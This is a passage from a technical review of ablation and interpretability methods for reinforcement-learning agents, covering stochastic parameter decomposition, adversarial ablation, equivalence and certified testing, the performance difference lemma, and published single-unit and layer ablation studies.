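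Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give a definition that settles the matter. They divide a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. Each component is a very simple matrix that reads one direction from the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output. For each input $x$, a component $c$ has an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the experimenter multiplies the component by

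$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c.$$

The network's output must stay approximately the same for *every* choice of the numbers $r_c$ between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays whole, one with importance 0.95 can lose up to 5%, and one with importance 0 can be removed partly or completely, whatever happens to the other unimportant components.

By this definition d and e are both important, because removing one and keeping the other changes the actions. If the definition only required the actions to stay the same when all the unimportant parts are removed at once, both would count as unimportant. Hadad and colleagues describe the same pattern in a small logic circuit, where two parts carry the same bit and cancel each other. Removing only one of them makes the circuit's output wrong, but removing both leaves it correct.

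The definition also rules out calling both a and b unimportant, even if the experimenter only wants to preserve the most probable action. Removing either one preserves that action, but removing both makes the agent choose at random. The definition doesn't specify which to keep. If b is marked removable, then a is important, even though removing a alone would also preserve the top action. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about networks that compensate for damage, where a component can be important in their sense even though the output doesn't depend on it.

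Testing every choice of $r_c$ is impossible, so the 2025 method draws the values at random. It trains small auxiliary networks to predict the components' importances and penalizes high values, so that as many components as possible are marked as removable. Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

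### Searching for the worst combination

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 active components, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

Removing all the unimportant components together is not a sufficient test. Someone could invent a separate component for each training input, choose its weights so that it alone gives the right output on that input, and mark it as unimportant on all the others. Removing everything unimportant would then leave the output intact on every training input, but the components would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network computes its answers. Testing combinations in which only some of the unimportant components are removed exposes this problem, because the invented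 components that remain interfere with the output. A decomposition that passes these tests also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the behaviour on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still work on both.

Random combinations turned out to be too weak a test, because a random draw shows how the network behaves under a typical combination, and the worst combination can do far more damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random draws alone, they could find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. So they added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the $r_c$ step by step to do as much damage as possible.

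A long enough search still broke the resulting decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Even in the ordinary test, keeping only the components with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached with about 12% of its training compute. Calling a component "unimportant" therefore involves a tolerance here too, and that tolerance is not very small.

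Full resistance to the adversary may be the wrong goal, though. A network can contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but each add a little noise, which normally mostly cancels. An unrestricted adversary can remove every circuit whose noise is negative and keep every one whose noise is positive, so that the remaining noise adds up and changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to call these circuits unimportant. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ across a whole batch of inputs, so that it finds systematic faults instead of fitting the noise in one input. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough, but suggest considering which combinations of circuits people would realistically remove. This seems sensible, but it means that "unimportant" depends partly on what someone plans to do with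 the network.

### What the demand would involve for a policy

Bushnaq and colleagues built these methods on toy networks and a language model, not on reinforcement-learning agents. For a policy, the natural output to preserve is the action distribution, and the requirement becomes

$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x)\,\|\,\pi_m(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_m$ is the policy after partial removals $m$. Each $m$ applies to all the situations in the average, so the search cannot exploit the noise in just one.

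The same test works on ordinary features, such as units or channels, without dividing up the weights. The experimenter replaces each suspect feature $F_j(x)$ with a blend of its true value and its mean $\mu_j$:

$$m_jF_j(x) + (1-m_j)\mu_j, \qquad 0 \le m_j \le 1.$$

In the toy agent, the worst blend for c gives a divergence of zero and the worst for b gives 0.073. For a and b together the worst is 0.60, when both are at their means and the agent chooses at random. With 20 suspect features there are already more than a million combinations of complete removals, so for a real policy the experimenter would need an adversary as well as random draws. (Shapley values also use many combinations, but average over them instead of seeking the worst.)

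Two further problems arise because an agent acts repeatedly. First, an ablated agent soon reaches different situations from the original agent, whereas a language model's test texts stay the same whatever the experimenter removes. The experimenter should therefore also compare the original and ablated policies in the situations that the ablated agent visits. Second, removing a component from a recurrent agent at step 10 may leave the action at that step unchanged but alter the action at step 50 through the internal state. The experimenter can therefore call a component unimportant at one step only if later actions also stay the same.

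### Tolerances and random comparisons

Unit b's value is 0.101 in total variation, so it counts as used with a tolerance of 0.05 but not with a tolerance of 0.15. An experimenter who picks the tolerance after seeing this value can reach either verdict, so they should set the tolerance beforehand, based on the smallest change that would matter for their question.

Comparing a feature with randomly chosen ones is useful for judging its relative importance, but it can't establish that the feature is unused. Zeroing a, b, c and d in turn gives KL divergences of 0.073, 0.073, 0 and 0.64. The effect of zeroing b is ordinary next to the other three, but the agent does use b. When an agent uses most of its features, a feature that matters no more than a random one may still matter.

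A better comparison is with parts that probably do nothing. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for circuits, the parts of a language model that researchers believe carry out a particular task. They added random paths to a circuit, assumed that these were irrelevant, and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. If removing one of the circuit's original connections had no more effect than this, they counted it as unnecessary. For two of the circuits researchers had found in trained models, removing 20% of the connections made little difference. In an agent, researchers could similarly compare a channel that may be unused with channels that demonstrably don't affect the policy.

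### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A statistically insignificant drop in performance after ablation does not show that a feature is unused. Suppose an intact agent succeeds in 18 of 20 episodes and the ablated agent in 16 of 20. A standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.66, far from significant, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the drop in the success rate runs from −12 to +32 percentage points. The data are compatible with a slight improvement and also with the loss of a third of the successes. With fewer episodes the difference would be even less significant, so an experimenter who relied on this test could make any feature appear unused by running very few.

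To support a claim of equivalence, the experimenter has to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance. In practice, this means showing that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, this takes about 280 episodes for each agent, even if both succeed in exactly 90% of them.

Shi and colleagues instead test for equivalence by assuming that the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other, within a tolerance, and looking for evidence against this. All four circuits from trained language models failed, which is good evidence that they are not equivalent to the full model. A pass would be weaker evidence of equivalence, because it could result from too few examples. The test also counts only which of the two scores higher on each example, so large differences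 in both directions could balance out.

### What certified testing guarantees

Experimenters often check their results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method that does. The experimenter first states exactly which average they want to know. For an ablated policy it could be

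$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d,\; v \sim R}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(x), \pi_v(x))\big],$$

where $R$ is the rule that supplies the replacement values. Total variation suits the method well because it requires scores between 0 and 1, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit and the experimenter would have to cap it.

If the number of trials $n$ is fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured average is within

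$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the measured average is 0.02. The margin of error must then be at most 0.03, which takes about 2,050 trials at 95% confidence. An experimenter who tests 256 channels and wants 95% confidence in all the verdicts together can divide $\delta$ by 256, which multiplies the number of trials by 2.5.

Asiaee uses *confidence sequences* for experimenters who want to check their results as trials accumulate. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each trial, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, *all* the intervals contain $\theta$. The experimenter can stop as soon as the upper end drops below the tolerance. The more efficient version is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of $\theta$. If a value is correct, the gambler is unlikely ever to multiply the starting money by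 $1/\delta$ by betting against it, so the method discards any value for which the gambler does. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than a simpler construction.

Asiaee tested the method on language-model circuits and on a classifier of handwritten digits, not on policies. In the classifier, he reduced a layer of 512 units to 256 and measured how often the smaller network agreed with the original when the values of some units came from another image. With a 10% chance of swapping each unit, keeping the units with the most variable activations gave 99.0% agreement, and the method certified agreement above 90% after 64 trials. But keeping 256 random units gave 95.4% agreement, which was also enough for a certificate after 249 trials, so a certificate doesn't show that the units were well chosen.

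The guarantee covers an average, so it doesn't limit the effect of the worst combination of removals. With an average total variation distance of 0.05, behaviour could still change completely in 5% of situations. The method also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently, but successive steps of one episode aren't independent. With a policy, it would be safer to take one randomly chosen step from each episode or to score each episode as a whole.

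### Unused where, after what replacement, and for which output?

The definition of $\theta$ contains three choices: the situations $d$, the replacement rule $R$, and the output to compare. Changing any of them can change whether the feature is judged unused.

The choice of test situations matters because a feature may have a function that isn't needed in the test. For example, a unit that detects lava is unused on every level without lava. Huang and colleagues altered the weights of recurrent networks trained to hold three bits in memory, while preserving their outputs on the task. Some of the altered networks then lost the memory when the delay was longer than usual.

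The outcome depends on the replacement rule, as the results for unit d showed, and on the severity of the intervention. When Asiaee raised the chance of swapping each unit from 10% to 50%, agreement for the network that had kept the most variable units fell from 99.0% to 68.9%, and none of the smaller networks received a certificate for 90%.

The choice of output matters most in *actor-critic* agents, which have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return still to come. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the two often share their early layers, even though they may benefit from different features. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To act perfectly, the agent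 only needs to know whether the current part is faulty, but the return still to come also depends on how many parts are left. In a shared network, a feature that counts the remaining parts could therefore be unused in choosing actions but essential to the critic's estimate.

Garcin and colleagues found that the actor and the critic encoded different information when given separate layers in a set of video games. They measured how much information the activations at one step carry about those at the next. This was 96% lower in the actor and 324% higher in the critic than in shared layers. They measured what the layers encode, not what the agent uses, but the result suggests that shared layers may hold a good deal of information that is useful only to the critic.

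Many agents don't use the critic after training, so a feature that affects only the value estimate has no effect on their behaviour. But if an agent chooses moves by searching ahead and comparing the estimated values of future positions, ablating such a feature could change its moves even if the network's immediate action probabilities stayed the same.

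## How does a change in actions relate to a loss of reward?

An agent's actions affect what it observes later, so its return can change by much more or much less than the change in its action distribution would suggest. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step along a mountain path. The intact agent never makes a wrong step, and an ablated version makes one in every thousand steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the intact agent's return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. If the ablated agent loses only that step's reward when it makes a wrong step, its return is lower by 0.1. If it goes over a cliff and earns nothing from then on, its return is lower by 9.1. In both cases, the total variation distance between the two agents' action distributions on the path is 0.001.

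Much of the relevant mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions but occasionally makes mistakes. Researchers call the growth of small errors *compounding*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains it as the inability to get back on track after a mistake. The same results apply to an ablated agent because it is in effect an imperfect copy of the intact one.

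### The performance difference lemma

Let $V_\pi(x)$ be the return that the intact agent can expect from situation $x$ onwards, and $Q_\pi(x,a)$ the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its usual policy. The difference is the action's *advantage*:

$$A_\pi(x,a) = Q_\pi(x,a) - V_\pi(x).$$

A negative advantage means the action is worse than what the intact agent does on average in that situation. Stepping over the cliff has an advantage of −100.

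Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these advantages fully account for the difference between two policies' returns. If $J$ is a policy's expected return, then

$$J(\pi_v) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_{\pi_v},\; a \sim \pi_v(x)}\big[A_\pi(x,a)\big].$$

Here $d_{\pi_v}$ describes how often the *ablated* agent visits each situation, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The change in return is the average advantage of the ablated agent's actions, calculated under the intact agent's policy, multiplied by the effective number of steps, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

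To see why this is true, we can imagine that the ablated agent plays while the intact agent is ready to take over at any moment. The advantage of each action is the expected change in total return if the takeover happens just after that action instead of just before it. When we add up these changes over the episode, with discounting, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the ablated agent's expected return for a whole episode minus the intact agent's.

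Of the ablated agent's discounted visits, 91% are on the cliff path and 9% are at the bottom of the cliff. The agent loses an average of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 per step on the path. At the bottom it can lose nothing more, so every advantage there is zero. The lemma therefore gives a loss of 0.91 × 0.1 × 100, or 9.1, as before.

The lemma averages over the situations that the ablated agent visits, so an experimenter who has only recordings of the intact agent can't apply it directly. Kakade and Langford call this kind of discrepancy a "measure mismatch".

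### A bound on the loss

The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can swap their roles and average over the intact agent's situations instead. Writing $\pi(a|x)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $x$, this gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_v) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_\pi}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a|x) - \pi_v(a|x)\big)\, Q_{\pi_v}(x,a)\Big].$$

If every reward is between 0 and 1, every $Q$ is between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total variation distance is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others, and each unit of it can change the sum by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

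$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_v)| \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(x), \pi_v(x))\big].$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ represents the number of steps on which the agent could make a mistake, and the other is the most reward the agent could lose from a single mistake. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves the same result in a different way, except for an extra factor of 2 because it allows negative rewards.

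The table applies the bound to the mountain path with γ = 0.99, where the maximum return is 100.

| Average total variation distance | Loss allowed by the bound | Loss if a wrong step is fatal | Loss if a wrong step costs only its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 84.0 | 5 |

At an average distance of 0.01, the bound allows the agent to lose all its reward, so it is uninformative. A tolerance of 0.05 may be reasonable for claiming that two action distributions are similar, but it guarantees nothing about return over such a long horizon. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) shows that the square-root inequality between this distance and KL divergence also holds for averages over situations. Guaranteeing an average distance of 0.001 this way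 therefore requires an even smaller average KL divergence, at most 0.000002 nats.

The bound is loose for many tasks, but nobody can tighten it much without making assumptions about the task. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes one choice at the start, then earns either +1 or −1 on every later step. The original agent makes the choice that leads to +1 90% of the time, and the altered agent makes it 85% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the first step has only 1% of the total weight, so the average total variation distance is 0.0005. The return still falls by 9.9, close to the maximum of 10 under their version of the bound.

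To estimate the average in the bound, the experimenter has to weight the recorded situations by the discount. A simple method from Kakade and Langford is to follow the agent, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keep the situation where it stops.

### When the agent can recover

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, discuss a number that separates the last two columns of the table. The *recoverability* parameter $\mu$ is the largest amount that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is 100 on the cliff path and 1 where the agent can simply carry on. If the intact agent always takes the same action in a given situation, the lemma gives

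$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_v) \le \frac{\mu}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_{\pi_v}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(x), \pi_v(x))\big].$$

When $\mu$ is small, the loss grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. To use this result, the experimenter has to measure the distance in the situations that the ablated agent visits in live play.

Foster and colleagues also trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an agent that played the Atari game BeamRider, using episodes of various lengths. They found that the imitators' shortfall in reward did not grow with episode length after adjusting for the larger rewards available in longer episodes. This is encouraging, but longer episodes also compensated the imitators with more examples to learn from, which an ablated agent does not get.

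For robots, the bound can also be unhelpful because total variation distance ignores how far apart two actions are. If two controllers each output an exact motor force, and the forces always differ slightly, the distance is 1, the maximum. Distances between the forces themselves are more informative, but *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes how errors in continuous control can compound exponentially.

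### Agents with memory

For a recurrent agent, $x$ again stands for the whole history, and leaving the history out can hide a large loss. Suppose an agent sees a red or green light, walks down a corridor, and has to turn left for red and right for green. The intact agent always turns correctly. An ablation erases its memory of the light, so it turns left or right at random. If the colours are equally common, both agents turn left at the junction half the time. Grouping situations by the current observation therefore gives a total variation distance of zero, although the success rate has halved. Grouping them by the whole history gives a distance of 0.5 at the junction.

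*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) bounds an imitator's shortfall in reward using an average over histories of this kind. To apply the same idea to an ablation, the experimenter should run the ablated network through the entire recorded history. Copying in the intact agent's internal state just before the junction would restore the memory that the ablation was meant to remove.

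### Why equal returns prove little about actions

The bound limits how much the return can change when the actions change, but equal returns don't imply similar actions. By the lemma, the returns are equal whenever the advantages average to zero, which happens if every advantage is zero or if positive and negative advantages cancel.

The changed actions may all have zero advantage, as with the two buttons that open the same door. Whole routes can also differ without changing the return. For example, if a goal lies five squares up and five squares left on an open grid, the 252 shortest routes to it all earn the same amount.

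An ablation may also change an agent's actions without changing its expected return, because the gains and losses cancel. A trained agent is rarely optimal, so an ablation can improve its play in some situations and harm it in others. Expected return also doesn't reflect risk. A route that always gives a reward of 50 has the same expected return as one that gives 0 or 100 with equal probability. So a pruned network may behave differently even if its score stays the same. In a game like Freeway, where always moving forward already earns a fair score, an ablated agent can lose a lot of information while its score drops only slightly.

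### Three explanations of a drop in reward

A lower return after an ablation does not by itself show that the agent needed the information in the feature. The replacement value may have put the later layers into an unfamiliar state, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Or the ablation may have caused only a small error that led the agent into a situation it never learned to handle.

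Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) give reason to take this last possibility seriously in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of lines, earns points for covering each segment and avoids five enemies. They then changed the game slightly. In one example, they filled in a single segment before play began. This left the agent closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. In the worst conditions, the agent mostly stood still. The altered boards were not especially hard, because new agents trained on them scored 77% of the normal reward when a few segments began filled and 90% when the player began in a random place.

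An agent can't reach a board with segments already filled in at the start, whether or not it has been ablated. Witty and colleagues also tested situations that an agent could reach but normally didn't. They made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game, or had it take over a game from another agent or a person. The agent had milder problems in these situations than on the altered boards, but it overestimated its future reward, whereas in normal play its errors were small and roughly balanced. A jump in this kind of error during an ablation experiment would be a useful sign that the agent has reached situations it doesn't normally encounter.

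### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest test is to compare the intact and ablated agents' action distributions on recordings of the intact agent, then again in live play. The intact agent reached every recorded situation itself, so a difference on the recordings can't come from the ablated agent straying into situations the intact agent wouldn't reach. A large difference on the recordings therefore suggests lost information or unfamiliar activations. If the difference on the recordings is tiny but the ablated agent loses much of its reward in live play, this suggests that rare errors lose a lot of reward.

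To find out how expensive, the experimenter can ablate the feature for a single step, restore it, and let the intact agent finish the episode. The average change in return, over steps sampled with the discount weighting, is what Kakade and Langford call the *policy advantage*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_\pi,\; a \sim \pi_v(x)}\big[A_\pi(x,a)\big].$$

This is the average in their lemma, except that $x$ comes from the intact agent's visits. Multiplying it by $1/(1-\gamma)$ predicts the loss under permanent ablation if the ablated agent kept to the usual situations. On the cliff path the prediction is 10 and the true loss is 9.1. (With a recurrent agent, the experimenter also has to decide whether to restore the internal state after the single step, since the ablation may have altered it.)

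The prediction can also be far too small. If a wrong step leads onto rough ground instead of over a cliff, the intact agent steps straight back and loses 1 point, but the ablated agent never finds its way back. The single-step test then predicts a loss of 0.1, while permanent ablation reduces reward by 9.1. The feature hardly matters on the path but is essential for getting back to it. Recordings of the intact agent can't show this, because that agent never leaves the path on its own.

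To test whether the ablated agent fails because it lacks the feature or because of the situation it has reached, the experimenter can let it play until it has strayed, then restore the feature. If the agent recovers, it was missing something the feature supplies. If it still fails, either it never learned to handle such situations or no agent could do well from there. Training a new agent to start from those situations, as Witty and colleagues did with their altered boards, would show which is true. The random actions they used provide another control. If an intact agent that makes random errors at the same rate loses as much reward as the ablated agent, the feature's content is not needed to explain the loss.

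None of these tests distinguishes lost information from unfamiliar activations, since both change the actions on recorded situations. The experimenter has to vary the replacement value to separate them. In the toy agent, for example, replacing unit d with zero harms performance, but replacing it with the best constant does not. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Spoofing on one step may cause a wrong turn that takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where it needs the missing information.

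### Changes inside an agent whose behaviour stays the same

All of these tests start from a change in actions or reward, but a network can also change internally while its policy stays almost the same. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) studies such changes by measuring how internal quantities respond to small changes in the training objective.

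The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiments, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. An earlier paper, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), used the same environment and showed that training passes through distinct phases. At first the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees. Later it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest route. Finally it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. At each transition, the *regret* (the best possible return minus the agent's return) falls sharply and an estimate of the network's complexity rises.

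To define a susceptibility, let $G(w)$ be the regret of a network with weights $w$. Elliott and colleagues consider weights near the trained ones and give each a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta G(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $n$ and $\beta$ set how strongly regret counts and $\varphi$ is a prior distribution. Weights that cost little reward are therefore likely. Next, they make one starting arrangement $s$ of mouse and cheese slightly more common, by mixing a fraction $h$ of extra episodes that start from $s$ into the training distribution. This changes the regret function, and so the probabilities of the weights. The susceptibility of a component $C$, such as one layer, is

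$$\chi_C(s) = \frac{1}{n\beta}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h}\, \mathbb{E}_h\big[O_C(w)\big]\Big|_{h=0},$$

where $O_C$ is the extra regret from changing only the weights in $C$. A positive value roughly means that more episodes from $s$ would make the component more complex, and a negative value means that they would make it simpler. The agent isn't retrained for this. The calculation uses randomly sampled weights close to the trained ones.

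In the first phase the policy ignores its input, but the susceptibilities already separate starting positions from which an up-and-left walk can reach the cheese from those where it can't. A few arrangements near the corner also stood out, and these mattered for later learning. When Elliott and colleagues removed them from training, 67% of runs reached the final phase, compared with 91% normally and 89% when they removed the mirror-image arrangements instead.

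At the start of the final phase, the agent goes straight to the cheese from every side, but the susceptibilities fall into two clusters. One cluster comes from the starting positions that the corner-seeking policy already handled, with the mouse to the right of the cheese, below it, or both. During the rest of training, the clusters gradually merge and the susceptibilities shrink about sevenfold on average, while the policy barely changes. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network simplifying how it computes a fixed policy.

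### The activation-steering check

Elliott and colleagues tested whether the clusters correspond to anything in the network's computation. They used agents trained with the cheese placed uniformly at random, so that training favoured no direction. Even so, the susceptibilities singled out one or two of the four directions in 80 of 101 runs, and the directions varied from run to run.

For each position they recorded a layer's activations $a$, then moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse and recorded the new activations $a_M$. They put the cheese back and replaced $a$ with

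$$a + s\,(a_M - a),$$

and found the smallest $s$ at which the agent's top action no longer led towards the cheese. At $s = 0$ nothing changes, and at $s = 1$ the layer has the mirrored activations. In the second fully connected layer, the singled-out directions needed an $s$ that was 0.076 larger on average (95% confidence interval 0.054 to 0.098), and the difference had the expected sign in 76% of 79 runs. The three layers before the policy's output all gave similar results. The first convolutional block gave a small difference in the opposite direction.

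This is good evidence that the clusters reflect a real difference in how the network handles the directions, but the two measures no longer agree later in training. By the end, directions met the same criterion in only 2 of 97 runs, though the ones that had met it earlier were still harder to steer. In agents trained with the cheese in the corner half the time, right and down were harder to steer in nearly all runs, including runs where they had not stood out in the susceptibilities. Elliott and colleagues had suggested that the network keeps a simpler routine from the corner-seeking phase. If so, the difference in steering should be smaller in runs that skipped this phase, but it was larger.

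The method also has limits. The theory assumes that training resembles the weighted sampling of networks described above, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do. It also assumes that an optimal agent gets the best possible outcome every time, which rules out most tasks involving chance. On a small grid, Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly and test every starting arrangement, but larger tasks would require many simulated episodes for each set of sampled weights. The researchers did not systematically check how much the clusters depend on the sampler's settings.

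A susceptibility near zero means that a component's complexity barely responds to a small change in the mix of starting positions. The agent may still use the component, because one that does the same indispensable job from every start could also have a susceptibility near zero.

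## What have ablations of single units, filters and layers found?

Most ablation experiments on trained agents have set a unit, a filter or a whole layer to zero. Some agents have performed as well as before with half a layer zeroed, while others have lost more than half their score after the ablation of a single unit.

### Robots and balancing poles

In 2018, Lillian and colleagues studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a curving wire without touching it. They split the second-to-last layer of its policy network into ten groups of neurons and set the weights and biases of one group at a time to zero. They showed each damaged network 24 fixed images of wires, without letting it drive the robot, and recorded how the chosen sideways movement and rotation changed, which gave 48 numbers per removal. They did this for five networks trained from scratch, then clustered the 50 removals by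 their effects.

Six clusters fitted the data best, and each contained groups from at least four of the five networks. Lillian and colleagues concluded that these networks, like brains, have regions with specialised functions, and that similar regions appear each time the network is trained. Only a few removals changed the actions substantially, and no single one left a network unable to make a given movement.

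The evidence for specialised regions is weaker than it seems. Removing a group shifted the output in the same direction on every image, whatever the wire looked like. Removing a constant contribution would do the same, as with unit d in the toy agent. The type of neuron also explains part of the pattern. These neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero or a positive number, so each one can push a given output in only one direction, and removing it can only push the output back. Replacing each group's activations with their averages would have shown how much of the group's effect depended on the image.

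Two years later, Meyes and colleagues measured how ablation affected the return of agents with two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units. They held a window of neighbouring units at zero for a whole episode, then moved the window along by ten units and repeated the test. The windows covered from 5% to 90% of a layer. The effects depended on both the layer and the task.

| Task | Windows in the first layer | Windows in the second layer |
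|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart, then balance it | return falls slowly as the window grows | return drops sharply even with small windows |
| Swing up a pendulum (no cart) | return falls slowly as the window grows | little effect up to about a third of the layer |
| Balance a pole on a cart (no swing-up) | little effect up to half of the layer | return drops sharply even with small windows |

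Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart. This fits the table, but each row comes from a different network, so the table doesn't show that one agent stores the two skills in different places. A more convincing test would be to start the agent that does both with the pole already upright and damage its first layer. If that layer only handles the swing-up, the agent should still balance the pole. One of their examples is evidence against this, because an agent with what seems to be first-layer damage still swung the pole up, held it briefly and dropped it.

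Ablating some windows raised the return above the intact agent's. Meyes and colleagues think some units compete with each other, so removing one side helps.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, from 2019, tested single channels in agents that controlled two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image, and a channel is the sheet of activations that one filter produces. The experimenters zeroed one channel at a time and counted how many fixed targets the arm reached within 20 steps, out of 80 for Fetch and 125 for Jaco.

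The Fetch agents performed almost as well whichever channel they lost. The Jaco agents had a harder task, with targets anywhere in a three-dimensional space, and the effects of losing a channel varied much more. A few first-layer channels were highly important, while the effects were more even across second-layer channels. The experimenters found no sign that training with random colours and textures made agents less sensitive to losing a channel, though they had expected it to produce more redundant features. Removing some channels improved performance, but only in conditions the agent hadn't trained for, such as noisy images. This suggests that the agents had overfitted to their training conditions.

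The same study tested whole layers in two ways. The first test checked whether a layer needed training by replacing its trained weights with the random ones it had before training. Nearly all the agents still worked well after this was done to their recurrent layer. They could still have been using memory, because an untrained recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next. The second test, described earlier, checked whether the agents used that information by holding the recurrent state constant at its average. Success fell from 98.3% to 65.8% in Fetch agents trained with random visuals and without joint sensors, and from 99.1% to 74.6% in Jaco agents trained with random visuals and joint sensors.

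### One pattern per action in a maze agent

An ordinary unit is hard to divide any further, because it passes a weighted sum through a nonlinear function. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a maze agent whose layers come apart more neatly. In a *bilinear* layer, each output is the product of two weighted sums of the input, $(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x)$. Any weighted combination of such outputs can be written as

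$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (f_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix, the $f_i$ are its eigenvectors and the $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern that the input can match, and its eigenvalue gives how strongly a match raises or lowers the output. To ablate a pattern, the experimenter drops its term from the sum.

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese. Many eigenvectors contributed to each action's score, but one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. When Oozeer and colleagues kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the mouse still solved nearly 100% of the mazes. This is good evidence that the last step of the decision can be very simple. Solving the maze may still be complicated, because the input $x$ to that step has already been through all the convolutional layers, and one pattern in it may summarise a great deal of earlier computation.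 The test also used only 20 mazes, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

With the whole last convolutional layer removed, the mouse still solved the mazes within the limit of 200 steps, but it took longer routes. The layer would seem unused if success were the only criterion, but it affects what the mouse does. The network adds the layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer. Results from probes trained to detect cheese at one position fit this explanation. Their F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect detector, was 40% on the layer's own output and 100% after the addition.

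Oozeer and colleagues also found that keeping two eigenvectors per output channel restored full performance, whether they did this in the last convolutional layer or in all of them. But this was bound to happen. A single output channel has just two filters, $u$ and $v$, so its matrix is

$$Q = \tfrac12\,(uv^{\top} + vu^{\top}),$$

which never has more than two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping two eigenvectors keeps the whole channel, apart from any constant terms, so the test removes nothing. (For keeping one per channel in every layer, the paper reports both failure and slow success. One of these probably refers to keeping none.)

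### Keep-only and remove tests

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on four Atari games while keeping their three convolutional layers frozen at their random initial weights. Only the later layers learned. The random filters turn the screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed FC1, a trained layer of 64 ReLUs. FC1 feeds a second trained layer of 64 units, and the network uses that layer's output to compute the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. All information about the screen has to pass through FC1's 64 units.

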